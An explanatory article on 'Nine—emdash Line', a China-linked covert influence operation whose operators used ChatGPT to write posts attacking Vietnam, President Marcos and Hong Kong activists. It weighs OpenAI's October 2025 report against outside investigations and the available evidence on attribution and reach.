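# "Nine—emdash Line": the China-linked influence operation that OpenAI reported in October 2025

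## Background: the October 2025 report and the South China Sea dispute

"Nine—emdash Line" is OpenAI's name for a covert influence operation, apparently from China, that used ChatGPT to write social media posts. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reported that the company had banned a small network of ChatGPT accounts behind the operation. Posts in English accused Vietnam of harming the environment of the South China Sea and attacked the Philippine president, Ferdinand Marcos Jr. Posts in Cantonese disparaged Hong Kong democracy activists, and a smaller number of English posts dealt with US politics. Hardly anyone outside the network reacted. The name is a pun on the nine-dash line, the boundary by which China claims most of the South China Sea, and the em dash, which appeared in the posts and which many readers now take for a sign of AI writing.

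### What an AI company can see

A covert influence operation is a coordinated attempt to sway opinion or politics while hiding who is behind it. The concealment makes it covert, whether the posts are true, false or plain opinion, and whether the people who write them work for a government or an advertising firm. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, also judges behavior rather than content, as it explained in its *Q3 2023 Adversarial Threat Report* (2023). It removes networks in which people coordinate through fake accounts to mislead others about who they are. Researchers call such accounts inauthentic.

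An AI company has the prompts, or instructions, that the operators of such a campaign type, and the text or images that the model returns. From these its investigators can learn what the operators wanted, which language they worked in and what else they asked about, and can read drafts that nobody posted. The company has no special access to what happens once the text leaves the chatbot, so its investigators have to search social media for matching words, as a journalist would. A platform such as X has the accounts, their login records and every reaction to every post, but not the conversation in which somebody requested the text.

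The October report also describes a Russian operation called "Stop News". Its operators had ChatGPT write a video script, cut it into two-sentence pieces and turn each piece into a prompt for another company's video generator. OpenAI's investigators found finished videos on TikTok and YouTube but could not confirm which service had made them. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a later case in which a user claimed that platforms had removed almost 200 of an operation's accounts within days, so the posts that OpenAI could still find were probably only part of what the operation had posted.

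### The report of 7 October 2025

OpenAI published its report on 7 October 2025. It contains seven case studies. Three concern hackers who used ChatGPT for malware or phishing (messages that trick people into giving up passwords or access). One covers scam networks that probably operated from Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria, and another covers individuals with apparent links to Chinese government bodies, some of whom wanted help with proposals for surveillance tools. The last two cover the influence operations "Stop News" and Nine—emdash Line.

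OpenAI said it had disrupted and reported over 40 networks since it began its public threat reports in February 2024. These included hackers and scammers as well as influence operations. Its investigators found that all these groups fitted AI into work they already did and seldom built new methods around it. They also described a "gray zone" of requests, such as translating a text or building a website, which could be innocent or abusive depending on who asks and why. A request for a short post about pollution at sea falls into this zone. The company therefore looks for patterns across many requests instead of judging each one alone.

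Both influence-operation cases follow the same four headings, which the hacking cases share:

- **Actor** covers who the users appeared to be, and what ties them to known groups.
- **Behavior** covers how they worked: the tasks they gave the model, the platforms they posted on, the way they ran their accounts.
- **Completions** covers what the model produced for them. "Completion" is the trade's word for a model's output.
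- **Impact** covers how far the material traveled and who, if anyone, responded.

The Nine—emdash Line case appears in the final seven pages of the report. OpenAI also published it as a separate web page, *Operation "Nine–emdash Line"* (2025). The page is dated 1 October, six days before the report came out, but a note at the top says the text was first published in the report. The date probably indicates only the month. Apart from small changes, the wording is identical, so the page does not independently corroborate the report.

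### The nine-dash line and the ruling against it

The nine-dash line on Chinese maps encloses most of the South China Sea. The Philippines challenged China's claim in 2013 under the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea, the treaty that defines coastal states' rights in the waters off their shores. A tribunal in The Hague ruled almost entirely in the Philippines' favor on 12 July 2016.

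The tribunal distinguished between using a sea and controlling it. Chinese sailors and fishermen had long worked these waters, but so had those of other countries, and the tribunal found no evidence of exclusive Chinese control, according to the Permanent Court of Arbitration, which administered the case. Before the treaty, the waters beyond each state's narrow territorial sea were high seas, open to ships of every nation, according to the abstract of *The South China Sea Arbitration (12 July 2016) PCA Case No. 2013-19*. Everyone was free to fish there, so fishing gave China no special title. The summary in Wolters Kluwer's *Permanent Court of Arbitration tribunal issues landmark interpretation of UNCLOS* adds that China gave up any historic rights it may have had by ratifying the treaty.

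The tribunal found that China has no legal basis for claiming historic rights to the resources inside the line. News reports often shorten this to a broader ruling that the line itself has no legal basis. The judges did not decide who owns the islands or draw a sea boundary between the two countries. They did fault China's conduct. *China's claims under nine-dash line contrary to UNCLOS*, in the Vietnamese newspaper Báo Đà Nẵng, reports their finding that China had done permanent and irreparable harm to the coral reefs of the Spratly Islands. The operation's posts blamed Vietnam for environmental damage in the same sea.

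The ruling binds China, but the court cannot enforce it, as DW noted the day it was issued (*Court finds China in wrong in S. China Sea*, 2016). China has never accepted the ruling, and when Manila marked the tenth anniversary in July 2026, China rejected the commemoration (Teng-Westergaard, *Manila Marks a Decade of the South China Sea Ruling*, 2026).

The Philippines regards the award as settled law. In the *Joint Statement on the 10th anniversary of the Philippines-China South China Sea* (2026), published by Global Affairs Canada, it and 13 other governments, including the United States and Japan, called the decision final and legally binding. Vietnam is more guarded. It rejects the nine-dash line and has had repeated standoffs with China, but it did not sign the statement. The Philippines was the only member of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) to sign, according to Inquirer's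 *PH, allies affirm arbitral ruling in joint statement* (2026).

A month earlier Vietnam's president, Tô Lâm, had visited Manila, where the two governments upgraded their partnership and agreed to closer defense and coast guard cooperation. In their joint statement, the leaders only "reaffirmed their positions" on the 2016 South China Sea arbitral award, wording that commits Vietnam to nothing new. The headline of Manila Bulletin's *Philippines, Vietnam reaffirm support for 2016 South China Sea arbitral ruling* (2026) goes further than the statement does.

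China thus has a maritime dispute with both of the governments that the operation targeted. This gives China a motive and is consistent with OpenAI's view of where the accounts came from, but it does not establish who typed the prompts.

### Marcos, the Dutertes and Beijing

In the Philippines, the operation entered an existing political feud. Marcos and Sara Duterte won the presidency and vice presidency together in a landslide in 2022, then fell out. *Midterm Outlooks* (2025), an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, describes the situation in early 2025. The House of Representatives had impeached the vice president over alleged misuse of confidential funds and threats against Marcos and his family. A conviction in the Senate would bar her from office for life and end her hopes of the presidency in 2028. Her father, former president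 Rodrigo Duterte, faced an International Criminal Court investigation into his violent anti-drug campaign, and the Marcos government had indicated that it might cooperate.

The Marcos and Duterte camps differ over China. Marcos has accused Rodrigo Duterte of being too lenient toward Beijing despite its aggression at sea. CSIS argued that candidates friendlier to China would make it easier for Beijing to pursue its aims, and that the feud gives Chinese influence campaigns an opening. It also cited a February 2025 finding that X accounts with Chinese names were spreading false stories against Marcos's stance on the South China Sea and defending the Duterte family.

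Still, hostility to Marcos is weak evidence of foreign involvement. The Marcos and Duterte families have both used online troll armies, and Duterte's supporters turned theirs on Marcos once the alliance broke. Rodrigo Duterte had repeatedly called Marcos a drug addict, and in July 2024 a deepfake video that appeared to show Marcos sniffing cocaine circulated among Duterte supporters. So when the operation's accounts accused Marcos of drug use, they were repeating a claim that many Filipinos had already heard from other Filipinos.

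### Spamouflage

OpenAI compared the operation's social media accounts with those of Spamouflage, a long-running, high-volume, China-linked network of inauthentic accounts that some researchers call Dragonbridge. Graphika, a company that analyzes social media networks, first described Spamouflage in *Cross-Platform Spam Network Targeted Hong Kong Protests* (Nimmo, Eib and Tamora, 2019). The report found hijacked and fake accounts on YouTube, Twitter and Facebook that attacked Guo Wengui, a Chinese billionaire living in New York, and later the Hong Kong protesters. The accounts posted cat videos, landscapes and clips from TikTok between their political posts. Graphika interpreted this filler as spam used for camouflage and named the network Spamouflage.

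One YouTube channel had over 796,000 views, nearly all of them for episodes of a British television comedy from the 1970s. It stopped posting in 2016, then returned in June 2019 with a video urging people in Hong Kong to support the extradition law that had prompted the protests. That video had 45 views. The operators had evidently bought or stolen the channel and clumsily left its old videos up.

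In its fourth report on Spamouflage, Graphika identified measurable reach for the first time, including among influencers in Latin America, Pakistan, the United Kingdom and Hong Kong. The network had also rebuilt itself after repeated removals.

The 2019 report did not establish who ran Spamouflage. In August 2023, *Raising Online Defenses Through Transparency and Collaboration* (Rosen, 2023) reported that Meta had tied activity on more than 50 apps to this single operation and had linked it to "individuals associated with Chinese law enforcement". Meta took down 7,704 Facebook accounts and 954 Facebook pages, according to The Hill's *Meta says it disrupted 'largest known cross-platform' China-linked disinformation campaign*.

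American prosecutors had described something similar that April. They charged 34 officers of China's Ministry of Public Security, the national police, and alleged that a Beijing task force had created thousands of fake personas to harass critics of the Communist Party. The U.S. Department of Justice's announcement, *34 Officers of People's Republic of China National Police Charged*, does not mention Spamouflage. The charges remain allegations, and the officers were still at large when prosecutors announced them. Firmer support came in February 2026, when OpenAI reported on a ChatGPT user with ties to Chinese law enforcement. The user's status reports described a website that OpenAI had connected to Spamouflage two years earlier.

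The combined evidence makes a good case that Chinese police personnel took part in Spamouflage. The same conclusion does not follow for every China-linked network that uses low-effort accounts and stock photographs, and OpenAI found no technical links between Spamouflage and Nine—emdash Line.

### The Breakout Scale

OpenAI rates an operation's reach on a scale that Ben Nimmo, first author of the Graphika report, published in 2020 through the Brookings Institution, a research organization in Washington. Nimmo later explained to Canadian parliamentarians why the scale was needed, in testimony on openparliament.ca. A Russian operation called Secondary Infektion had posted hundreds of items on hundreds of platforms over five years, so a count of posts would have made it look formidable, but apparently no real person had seen any of them.

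In *The Breakout Scale*, Nimmo therefore asks where the material went, using only evidence that outsiders can observe and check. A "community" here is a group of users among whom the material circulates.

| Category | Test |
|---|---|
| One | It spreads within one community on one platform. |
| Two | It spreads within one community on several platforms, or across several communities on one platform. |
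| Three | It spreads across several platforms and reaches several communities. |
| Four | Mainstream media amplify it, so that it leaves social media altogether. |
| Five | Celebrities, political candidates or other prominent people amplify it. |
| Six | It triggers a policy response or other concrete action, or it includes a call for violence. |

The scale measures how far an operation spreads, not whether it changes anyone's mind. It suits operations meant to go viral but works less well for those with other aims, a limit that *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* takes as its starting point. OpenAI has made a similar complaint about simple counts, writing in *AI and the Future of Democratic Defense* that anyone who still measures Chinese operations by likes and retweets is "missing the point", because some of them are meant to intimidate a handful of dissidents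 and need no wider audience.

Nimmo is now principal investigator on OpenAI's intelligence and investigations team, according to Axios' *Chinese law enforcement tried using ChatGPT to discredit Japan's PM, OpenAI says* (2026), and is listed first among the October 2025 report's seven authors. He therefore helped to compare the new operation with Spamouflage, which he had helped to name, and to rate it on the scale he had devised. Few people are better placed to do this, but his involvement does not provide an outside check.

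The report also describes Category Two differently from Nimmo's original. OpenAI put Nine—emdash Line in that category, which it described as activity on multiple platforms with "no breakout or minimal engagement". Nimmo's test does not include engagement (likes, replies, reposts and similar reactions), and an operation can meet it on a single platform if it spreads to several communities there.

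## What the operators wrote with ChatGPT and where they posted it

The operators mostly asked ChatGPT for short social media comments in bulk. They ran four campaigns, about Vietnam, the Philippine president, Hong Kong and the United States, and OpenAI traced the text to X, Instagram and TikTok. They made fewer requests about research and ways to win an audience.

### Vietnam and the reefs

The English posts that accused Vietnam of harming the South China Sea's environment went mostly to X. The news site Philstar.com had independently found part of the same network, and Daily Tribune's *Virtual WPS warfare on X* (2025) quotes some of the wording. (WPS is the West Philippine Sea, Manila's name for the waters it claims.) Accounts posted one script more than a dozen times, complaining that Vietnam kept reclaiming land, which "shows how severe the exploitation of the people is". Other posts claimed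 that Hanoi's military spending was impoverishing the Vietnamese, which helps explain the reference to exploitation. OpenAI confirms that these accounts belonged to the network, but not that ChatGPT wrote this line about exploitation.

The environmental accusation has substance. To make an artificial island, dredgers dig up the seabed for harbors, channels and fill, and builders pile the material on top of shallow reef. This does irreparable damage to the reef's structure and health, according to CSIS's *China and Vietnam Are Driving Reef Destruction in the South China Sea*. The Asia Maritime Transparency Initiative (AMTI), a CSIS project, measures the damage from satellite images. AMTI's *Keeping Score* gives these totals for the two countries:

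| | Vietnam | China | Vietnam's total as a share of China's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial land | 2,771 acres | 5,460 acres | 51% |
| Reef destroyed | 4,120 acres | 6,224 acres | 66% |

The figures date from 8 May 2026, according to The Star's *Vietnam adds hundreds of acres in South China Sea island-building effort* (2026). Vietnam had added 534 acres of land since AMTI's previous measurement in March 2025. "Reef destroyed" covers reef under landfill and reef that dredgers dug up. This figure probably understates the harm from both countries because currents carry loosened sediment onto reefs where nobody has built anything, according to Lowy Institute's *As South China Sea reefs die, states need to rise above debate*.

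The gap between China's and Vietnam's reef destruction was narrower while the operation was posting, and in early 2025 Vietnam seemed to be catching up. Then, in October 2025, the month of OpenAI's report, China began major dredging at Antelope Reef in the Paracel Islands, its first significant island-building since 2017, according to AMTI's *Antelope Reef Could Now Be the Largest Island*. Without Antelope Reef, Vietnam's reef destruction would amount to 89 percent of China's. The dredging now appears complete, and AMTI's *Is a New Chinese Runway Taking Flight at Antelope Reef* measures the island at 1,458 acres. That is about 30 acres less than AMTI's earlier estimate, too little to change the comparison.

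The posts were about real and extensive coral destruction, but according to Daily Tribune, they entirely ignored China's much larger island-building. A reader who knew only the posts would have mistaken the second-largest destroyer of reefs for the largest.

This line of attack is also years older than the operation. AMTI's *Vietnam's Island Building* describes China deflecting criticism of its own construction by accusing other claimants, especially Vietnam. At the time, Vietnam had created just over 120 acres of land, without large-scale dredging, and China almost 3,000, so the accusation was much weaker then than it is now. *Influence ops target journalists, expert as China vessels patrol West Philippine Sea* (Chi, 2024) reports that in 2023 unidentifiable senders tried the same approach on the Philippine press, sending around seven messages to four journalists and the maritime expert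 Jay Batongbacal. The messages drew attention away from Chinese ships and toward Vietnam's supposed "militarization" of the same waters.

Beijing also makes environmental accusations openly. In August 2026 it published an assessment that found coral cover had fallen by nearly 70 percent since 2016 around Sandy Cay, a feature over which China and the Philippines have been blaming each other. The Lowy Institute article interprets the assessment as a way to hold the Philippines responsible. More broadly, it criticizes governments in the region for now collecting reef data to win arguments when they could use it to manage the reefs together.

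### The Marcos posts and an old deepfake

The second campaign, also in English, attacked Ferdinand Marcos Jr. Many of the posts alleged that someone had caught him using drugs, and one on X mentioned a "drug scandal". Others accused him of manipulating elections. ChatGPT wrote the text, but OpenAI says its models did not make the video that accompanied the drug posts.

That video was the July 2024 deepfake of Marcos sniffing what looked like cocaine, by then more than 14 months old. (A deepfake is video or audio made or altered with AI to show something that did not happen.) *Polvoron video crumbles*, by the Philippine fact-checkers VERA Files, says the publishers called it the "polvoron" video after a crumbly Filipino sweet whose name was used as a euphemism for cocaine.

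Claire Contreras, a Filipino-American video blogger known as Maharlika, released the video. *Officials debunk viral video showing Marcos using drugs* (Tupas, 2024) describes her as a supporter of Rodrigo Duterte. She teased the video on Facebook on 21 July 2024, then livestreamed it at a pro-Duterte rally in Los Angeles. It was already the morning of 22 July in Manila, hours before Marcos was due to give his annual State of the Nation Address.

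The Philippine Department of National Defense responded the same day, calling the video fake and "a maliciously crude attempt to destabilize the administration", according to *DND dismisses circulating video of Marcos as 'fake'* (2024). It added that releasing the video in the United States was a cowardly way to escape Philippine criminal law. The department is part of the president's own government, and it issued the denial before there were any forensic results.

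By 23 July, the National Bureau of Investigation and the national police had each analyzed the video, and both analyses suggested that the man was not Marcos, according to *Man in drug video not President Marcos* (Mangosing, 2024). The bureau's examiners compared the man's ear with a photograph of the president's right ear and found that the two did not match, as PhilSTAR Life's *Man in viral drug video not Marcos* (2024) explains. The mismatch is good evidence that the man is somebody else, but it does not show whether AI was involved, since a lookalike's ear would also fail to match. Evidence on that point came from outside the government, when the Deepfakes Analysis Unit, working with VERA Files, found traces of facial manipulation.

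The Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank in Canberra, then looked at who was spreading the video. ASPI's *China’s high stakes and deepfakes in the Philippines* reports at least 80 inauthentic X accounts that had reshared it since 25 July 2024, and at least 11 YouTube videos. The copies appeared to be screen recordings of Contreras's livestream. ASPI judged that the accounts were likely part of Spamouflage. The institute's researchers had several reasons:

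- Almost all the accounts dated from 2024. They were active only between 9:19 a.m. and just before 4 p.m. Beijing time and were quieter from noon to 2 p.m., presumably for lunch.
- They typically had female Western names, such as Susan Jones.
- An account called Lisa Carter captioned the video "#Marcos,Drug Abuser" with a wide comma of the kind found in Chinese, Japanese and Korean fonts.
- The same account posted images of Guo Wengui, the billionaire whom Spamouflage was already attacking in 2019.

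The office hours are weaker evidence of a link to China than they look, because Manila is in the same time zone as Beijing and a Philippine troll farm would work the same hours. The comma is stronger evidence, since Filipinos write in the Latin alphabet. The operators' interest in Guo is stronger still, because Duterte's supporters had no obvious reason to care about him.

ASPI's researchers thought the campaign was new in that Chinese operators were promoting material made by domestic partisans. They did not know who had created the deepfake. They noted that Contreras might have made it herself, since her YouTube channel had videos with her face pasted into *Wonder Woman* and other films. They also considered it plausible that the Chinese government had supported the video or known about it beforehand, because Spamouflage usually coordinates with other covert operations. That general pattern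 is not evidence about this video, and the operators did not need advance knowledge to copy a livestream three days after the event.

The 80 accounts attracted little engagement. ASPI contrasted them with a China-based network that Meta removed in 2020, which had supported the Dutertes through two pages with about 57,000 and 40,000 followers. Balbedina, writing for the Philippine news site PressOne.ph, described another network with Chinese links that targeted Marcos and also shared genuine news stories from Rappler and Philstar in which Vice President Sara Duterte criticized the administration.

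According to OpenAI, some of the videos in the Nine—emdash Line posts had already been identified by ASPI. The operators used ChatGPT to write new captions for this old material, but the most inflammatory part of the campaign was made without it. OpenAI later found an account in another operation from China posting images of Marcos that the Nine—emdash Line accounts had already shared.

### Hong Kong, for and against

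The operators asked ChatGPT for large sets of comments in Cantonese, the language most people in Hong Kong speak, and posted them on X and Instagram. The main targets were Jimmy Lai, founder of the now-closed newspaper *Apple Daily*; Nathan Law, a former legislator living in exile in Britain; and Agnes Chow, a former student activist who left for Canada. Some comments portrayed them as criminals or traitors. Others defended Hong Kong's national security laws, under which the authorities have prosecuted Lai and offered a reward for Law's arrest.

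One post on X attacked Lai together with Jeffrey Ngo, an activist based in the United States. In OpenAI's translation, it asked whether the two could whitewash themselves by obtaining "asylum" abroad and declared that "Hong Kong chaos criminals are not heroes". The asylum accusation makes no sense for Lai, who had stayed in Hong Kong and had been in jail there since the end of 2020. Anyone who followed Hong Kong politics closely enough to care about the post would probably have noticed the mistake.

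The same operator then used a second account to post a reply generated with ChatGPT, saying that the two men had "the courage to step forward and speak the truth" and comparing them favorably with a Hong Kong where everything was silent. Every reaction to the original post came from the operation's own accounts.

OpenAI calls this case unusual but does not explain why the operation published a fairly good defense of the people it was trying to discredit. The operator may have wanted the thread to look like a real argument so that strangers would join in, since disagreement makes a staged conversation more believable. Scammers in the same OpenAI report, who probably worked from Cambodia, did something similar. They invited people into WhatsApp groups where half a dozen accounts were chatting about investments. One account played the expert and the others played investors with varying degrees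 of confidence. The scammers had written the whole conversation in Chinese and had ChatGPT translate it in a single block. The Hong Kong operator may also have been testing what the model would write, or may have had a quota of replies to fill.

### Fentanyl and a TikTok challenge

The American campaign was the smallest. Some of its English posts were about the wave of deaths from fentanyl, a synthetic opioid. The US government has long accused Chinese companies of supplying the chemicals traffickers use to make the drug, so the Chinese government has an interest in how Americans explain the crisis. OpenAI does not say whom the posts blamed.

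The operators asked ChatGPT how to start a TikTok challenge, in which one user posts a video on a theme and invites others to film their own versions. They wanted people to post under #MyImmigrantStory, a hashtag that had been widely used for years. OpenAI thinks they probably hoped to benefit from its popularity. They had the model suggest ideas, then write a script for a post and recommend background music and pictures. OpenAI's investigators later found the content on TikTok.

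OpenAI describes this request for growth advice as new for the network. A challenge works only if strangers take part, whereas operators can fill X with comments about Vietnam by themselves. OpenAI mentions nobody who took part. The political aim is also harder to identify than in the other campaigns, because immigrants' stories can be used to praise the United States or to condemn it, and the hashtag suits either purpose. The operators may have wanted to build an audience first and decide later what to tell it.

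### Research requests, and what ChatGPT added

The operators also asked ChatGPT for niche blogs and forums, and for loosely regulated forums and social media sites in Europe, America or Southeast Asia. Such lists would help someone find places to post where moderators were less likely to intervene, though OpenAI does not report that the operators used them.

The operators also asked for lists of common Tibetan names. OpenAI had seen such requests in other cases, where the names later appeared on inauthentic accounts. None of the four campaigns concerned Tibet, so the operators may have been preparing a fifth or doing other work outside the banned accounts.

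These requests resembled ordinary web searches and returned similar results. OpenAI concluded that AI gave the operators "greater convenience, but not necessarily a greater capability" in both research and writing. This conclusion is persuasive for the research, because a search engine would have found the same forums and names.

It is less clear whether the operators needed ChatGPT for the writing. Two earlier cases support OpenAI's view. Spamouflage was attacking Hong Kong protesters in 2019, years before ChatGPT existed, and the 80 accounts ASPI identified spread the Marcos video with captions as crude as Lisa Carter's. But written Cantonese differs from standard written Chinese in vocabulary and grammar, and a Mandarin speaker from the mainland cannot simply improvise it. If the operators did not know Cantonese, they would have had to hire someone who did to write what ChatGPT wrote for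 them. OpenAI does not say what languages they knew, and its "not necessarily" allows for this possibility. OpenAI also has an interest in the answer, since it sells ChatGPT.

Convenience can also matter if it lets a small team run four campaigns in two languages at once. Here, the team mostly gained volume. Better prose did not make up for the error in a post that put Jimmy Lai in the wrong country.

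### The name and the em dash

OpenAI has punctuated the name "Nine—emdash Line" inconsistently. The name is a pun on the nine-dash line and the em dash, the long dash that sets off part of a sentence. The heading in OpenAI's report uses an em dash, the OpenAI web page uses the shorter en dash, and a later report uses a hyphen.

OpenAI's investigators could match posts on X against what ChatGPT had written for the banned accounts, so they did not need the em dashes that the operation's name puns on. Someone who sees only the post has much weaker evidence. People used em dashes for centuries before chatbots existed, chatbots learned the habit from them, and common word processors insert the dash automatically when a writer types two hyphens. The strength of a dash as evidence depends on how much more often dashes appear in AI text than in text by people who write in the same setting. Even where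 that difference is large, a single dash in a two-sentence post is weak evidence, and it cannot show which chatbot wrote the text or who asked for it.

The lack of a dash is no more reliable. The report also covers a scam network, probably based in Cambodia, that told ChatGPT to leave out em dashes or apparently deleted them by hand before anyone saw the text. People had been discussing the dash online for months as a possible sign of AI, and OpenAI inferred that the scammers knew about the discussion. As more operators remove their dashes, those that remain will increasingly come from careless operators and from people who like em dashes.

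## Who ran it, how far it reached and what happened after the bans

The operation's posts found almost no audience, and the accounts that published them give only indirect evidence of who was behind it.

### An audience of unknown size

OpenAI rated the operation Category Two because its posts appeared on several platforms but mostly drew little or no engagement. On X and Instagram, often the only replies and reposts came from other accounts the operators controlled.

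Outsiders cannot check this rating, because OpenAI published no figures with it. The company called the banned ChatGPT accounts "a small network" but did not say how many there were or when it banned them. It also did not give the number of social media accounts, posts or views. OpenAI did give figures for "Stop News", another operation in the same report. Its main X account had 172 followers and at most four reposts of any one post, while its 50 YouTube videos had about 255,000 views in total. OpenAI placed "Stop News" in Category Two as well, so readers can infer little from the rating alone about how many people saw the posts from Nine—emdash Line.

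The missing view counts matter most, because people can read a post without reacting to it. Maria Riofrio, a researcher at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research institute, found an example in a later campaign against Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi. One post accusing Takaichi of belonging to a cult had two likes but more than 1,000 views, BusinessWorld reported. Some of those views may have come from the operators. Low engagement is still decent evidence that a post failed, since strangers who found it persuasive or infuriating would normally react in some way.

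President Marcos became less popular in 2025. *Rewriting reality* (2025), by the Philippine Center for Investigative Journalism (PCIJ), cites a survey in which trust in him had plunged and concludes that "sustained propaganda paid off". That conclusion covers many campaigns, most of them domestic, and the year also brought what PCIJ calls the largest corruption scandal in Philippine history. The survey does not link the fall in trust to the operation's accounts, which hardly anyone replied to.

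### The "copypasta army"

The best public numbers come from Philstar.com, which published an investigation of the part of the network that it had found, a "copypasta army" on X, on 25 August 2025, six weeks before OpenAI's report. (Copypasta is slang for text that people copy and paste over and over.)

Thinkfi, an Indian digital forensics firm, collected over 3,000 posts dating from November 2024 to June 2025. Philstar.com's journalists then isolated nearly 1,000 identical or similarly worded posts against Vietnam, from 71 accounts, according to Daily Tribune. They had several reasons to think that the accounts worked together:

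- **Timing.** Many accounts posted the same message within minutes of each other, and sometimes within seconds. People who copy a popular slogan usually do so over hours or days.
- **Wording.** Several scripts recurred with the same phrases in the same order.
- **Tabs.** Some posts had tab characters where there should have been spaces. In most web forms the tab key moves the cursor to the next field, so a tab inside a post has usually arrived by pasting. A spreadsheet is a likely source, because text copied from neighboring cells comes with tabs between them.
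- **Empty accounts.** Most had no followers and no original posts, and many had AI-generated profile pictures. A couple seemed to exist only to portray Vietnam, and not China, as the main aggressor in the South China Sea.

Together, these signs make coordination almost certain. They are weaker evidence of automation, although Daily Tribune calls the accounts bots. A few people running many accounts by hand from a shared spreadsheet could produce the same pattern.

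The accounts published nearly 1,000 posts over eight months, which is about four a day, or 14 per account for the whole period, although Daily Tribune writes that they "bombarded" X. People see posts from an account without followers only if they search for the subject, read the replies to somebody else's post or X's algorithm recommends them.

The figure of 71 is a rough minimum for the operation's X accounts. OpenAI did not publish its own list or say how many of the 71 it had confirmed. The other 2,000 or so posts in Thinkfi's collection should not be counted, because Philstar.com set them aside.

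### The case for a Chinese origin

OpenAI described the banned accounts as "potentially affiliated with a covert influence operation originating from China". It hedged on whether the accounts were part of the operation, but stated without qualification that the operation came from China.

OpenAI did not publish the evidence from inside ChatGPT that might support this, such as the language of the prompts or the hours of use. In the same report, it was more cautious about a group of Korean-speaking hackers. It said it could not independently attribute their activity, even though their language, active hours and choice of subjects were all consistent with North Korea. OpenAI may well have better evidence on Nine—emdash Line than it published, but outsiders can judge only by what the accounts posted and how they looked.

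The accounts reused hashtags, images and videos from earlier Chinese operations. They had stock photographs as profile pictures, or default handles, the usernames that a platform assigns automatically. OpenAI recognized these habits, but they are weak evidence of who ran the accounts. Anyone can download a video and post it again, and the Marcos deepfake had first reached the public through a Duterte supporter. Any operator in a hurry might also keep a default handle.

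Operators can also buy accounts ready-made. The Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), a research group at the Atlantic Council, found two Spamouflage profiles that displayed the logo of a Telegram shop selling Facebook profiles. Two customers of such a shop could have very similar accounts without knowing of each other. Crude accounts and repetitive comments are also not unique to China. DFRLab's *Two coordinated networks, one domestic, one foreign* describes a Filipino network, possibly connected to an army unit, that left formulaic comments and AI-made images on the same activists' pages as Spamouflage did.

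The range of subjects is much better evidence. A Filipino troll working for the Dutertes might attack Marcos, and perhaps Vietnam, but would have little reason to post in Cantonese about Jimmy Lai or ask for lists of Tibetan names. Beijing has an interest in all of these subjects. According to BusinessWorld, Google's threat researchers gave Reuters a similar list of targets in early 2026 for Dragonbridge, their name for Spamouflage. The list included the United States, overseas dissidents, the Philippine administration and Vietnam's activities in the South China Sea.

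This match makes a connection with Spamouflage more plausible, but two teams working for the same client would also have the same targets. A technical link would be stronger evidence. OpenAI had one in a hacking case in its October report, where someone had used the same email address to register a ChatGPT account and, reportedly, to send phishing messages. It found no technical link between Nine—emdash Line and Spamouflage, so it claimed only "some resemblance".

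Proof that the operation came from China would not show who employed its operators, because China sometimes hires contractors for influence work. In April 2025 Senator Francis Tolentino told a Philippine Senate hearing that the Chinese embassy had hired InfinitUs Marketing Solutions, a public relations firm in Makati, Metro Manila. The news site Rappler later obtained internal documents about the firm's 3.7-million-peso operation, according to PCIJ. The firm's fake accounts posed as teachers, government employees and construction workers. A Reuters investigation published by Interaksyon, *How China waged an infowar against U.S. interests in the Philippines* (2025), also reported that China had hired a Philippine firm to run fake accounts. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes users who probably worked for a private Chinese technology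 company that had provincial governments as clients.

The operators of Nine—emdash Line could have been police officers, employees of a Chinese contractor or freelancers. A marketing firm in Manila is less likely, given the Hong Kong campaign. The public evidence supports the view that they worked from China toward aims that Beijing shares, but it gives no good reason to choose among the possible employers.

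### The network that PressOne.ph tracked

Journalists at PressOne.ph had been watching a similar network on X for almost a year when OpenAI's report came out. They first noticed it on 11 November 2024, soon after Marcos signed two laws on the country's maritime zones and sea lanes. Between 10:49 and 10:53 that morning, 25 accounts posted the same screenshot from the fake drug video with the caption "#Marcos,Drug Abuser#", according to Balbedina. These accounts had Chinese usernames and were all created in September 2024. Other accounts in the network had usernames made up of a generic first name, three letters of a supposed surname and a string of numbers.

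The caption is almost the same as the one ASPI found on the "Lisa Carter" account. The comma ends the hashtag before the phrase is complete. Two groups are unlikely to have independently made this mistake in the same words, though one could have copied the other. The caption is therefore stronger evidence than the video of a link between the networks that PressOne.ph and ASPI reported.

PressOne.ph also found 155 similar posts dated between 28 May and 4 November 2024. Claire Contreras did not release the video until July, so the earliest posts may have made the accusation without the footage. If any of them contained it, somebody in the network had the video before the public did, which would support ASPI's suspicion that the Chinese government may have known about it in advance. An earlier copy may have existed, since the Initiative for Media Freedom, a Philippine project, had reported the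 presence of a "polvoron" video in December 2023.

The network looks a good deal like the one that Philstar.com investigated:

| | Philstar.com and Thinkfi | PressOne.ph |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts on X | 71 | 223 by 16 April 2025 |
| Posts | Nearly 1,000 | 3,458 by 16 April 2025 |
| Period of activity | November 2024 to June 2025 | May 2024 to June 2025 |
| Main subject | Vietnam's island-building | Marcos and the drug video |
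| Other subjects | Support for the Dutertes, attacks on Marcos | News stories about Sara Duterte, criticism of the US role at sea |
| In OpenAI's case study? | Yes, as a subset of the network | No |

The dates and politics overlap, so some of the accounts could well be the same. But neither OpenAI nor PressOne.ph says that they are, and someone would have to compare the usernames to find out. Until then, 223 is not an estimate of the size of Nine—emdash Line, and adding it to 71 could count some accounts twice.

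### China's replies

Chinese officials have repeatedly denied accusations of this kind. The following statements answered other reports, and none of them is about Nine—emdash Line in particular:

- After OpenAI's threat report of June 2025, China's foreign ministry told Reuters that there was "no basis" for the company's claims, according to Tech Monitor.
- In response to the Reuters investigation of the Philippine marketing firm in October 2025, Beijing said that it does not interfere in other countries' internal affairs.
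- In February 2026 Liu Pengyu, a spokesperson for the Chinese embassy in Washington, called FDD's analysis of a network that attacked Takaichi and Marcos "groundless". Liu added that the Chinese government "consistently opposes and combats the use of fake accounts".
- The embassy said that it was not familiar with OpenAI's research when the company published its June 2026 report, but that it opposed "groundless attacks or smears against China". Reuters' *Chinese propagandists stoking dissent over Trump tariffs and data centres, OpenAI says* carried the reply.

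The Chinese embassy in Manila also denied interfering in the 2025 Philippine midterm elections, after the country's National Security Council told senators that it saw signs of interference.

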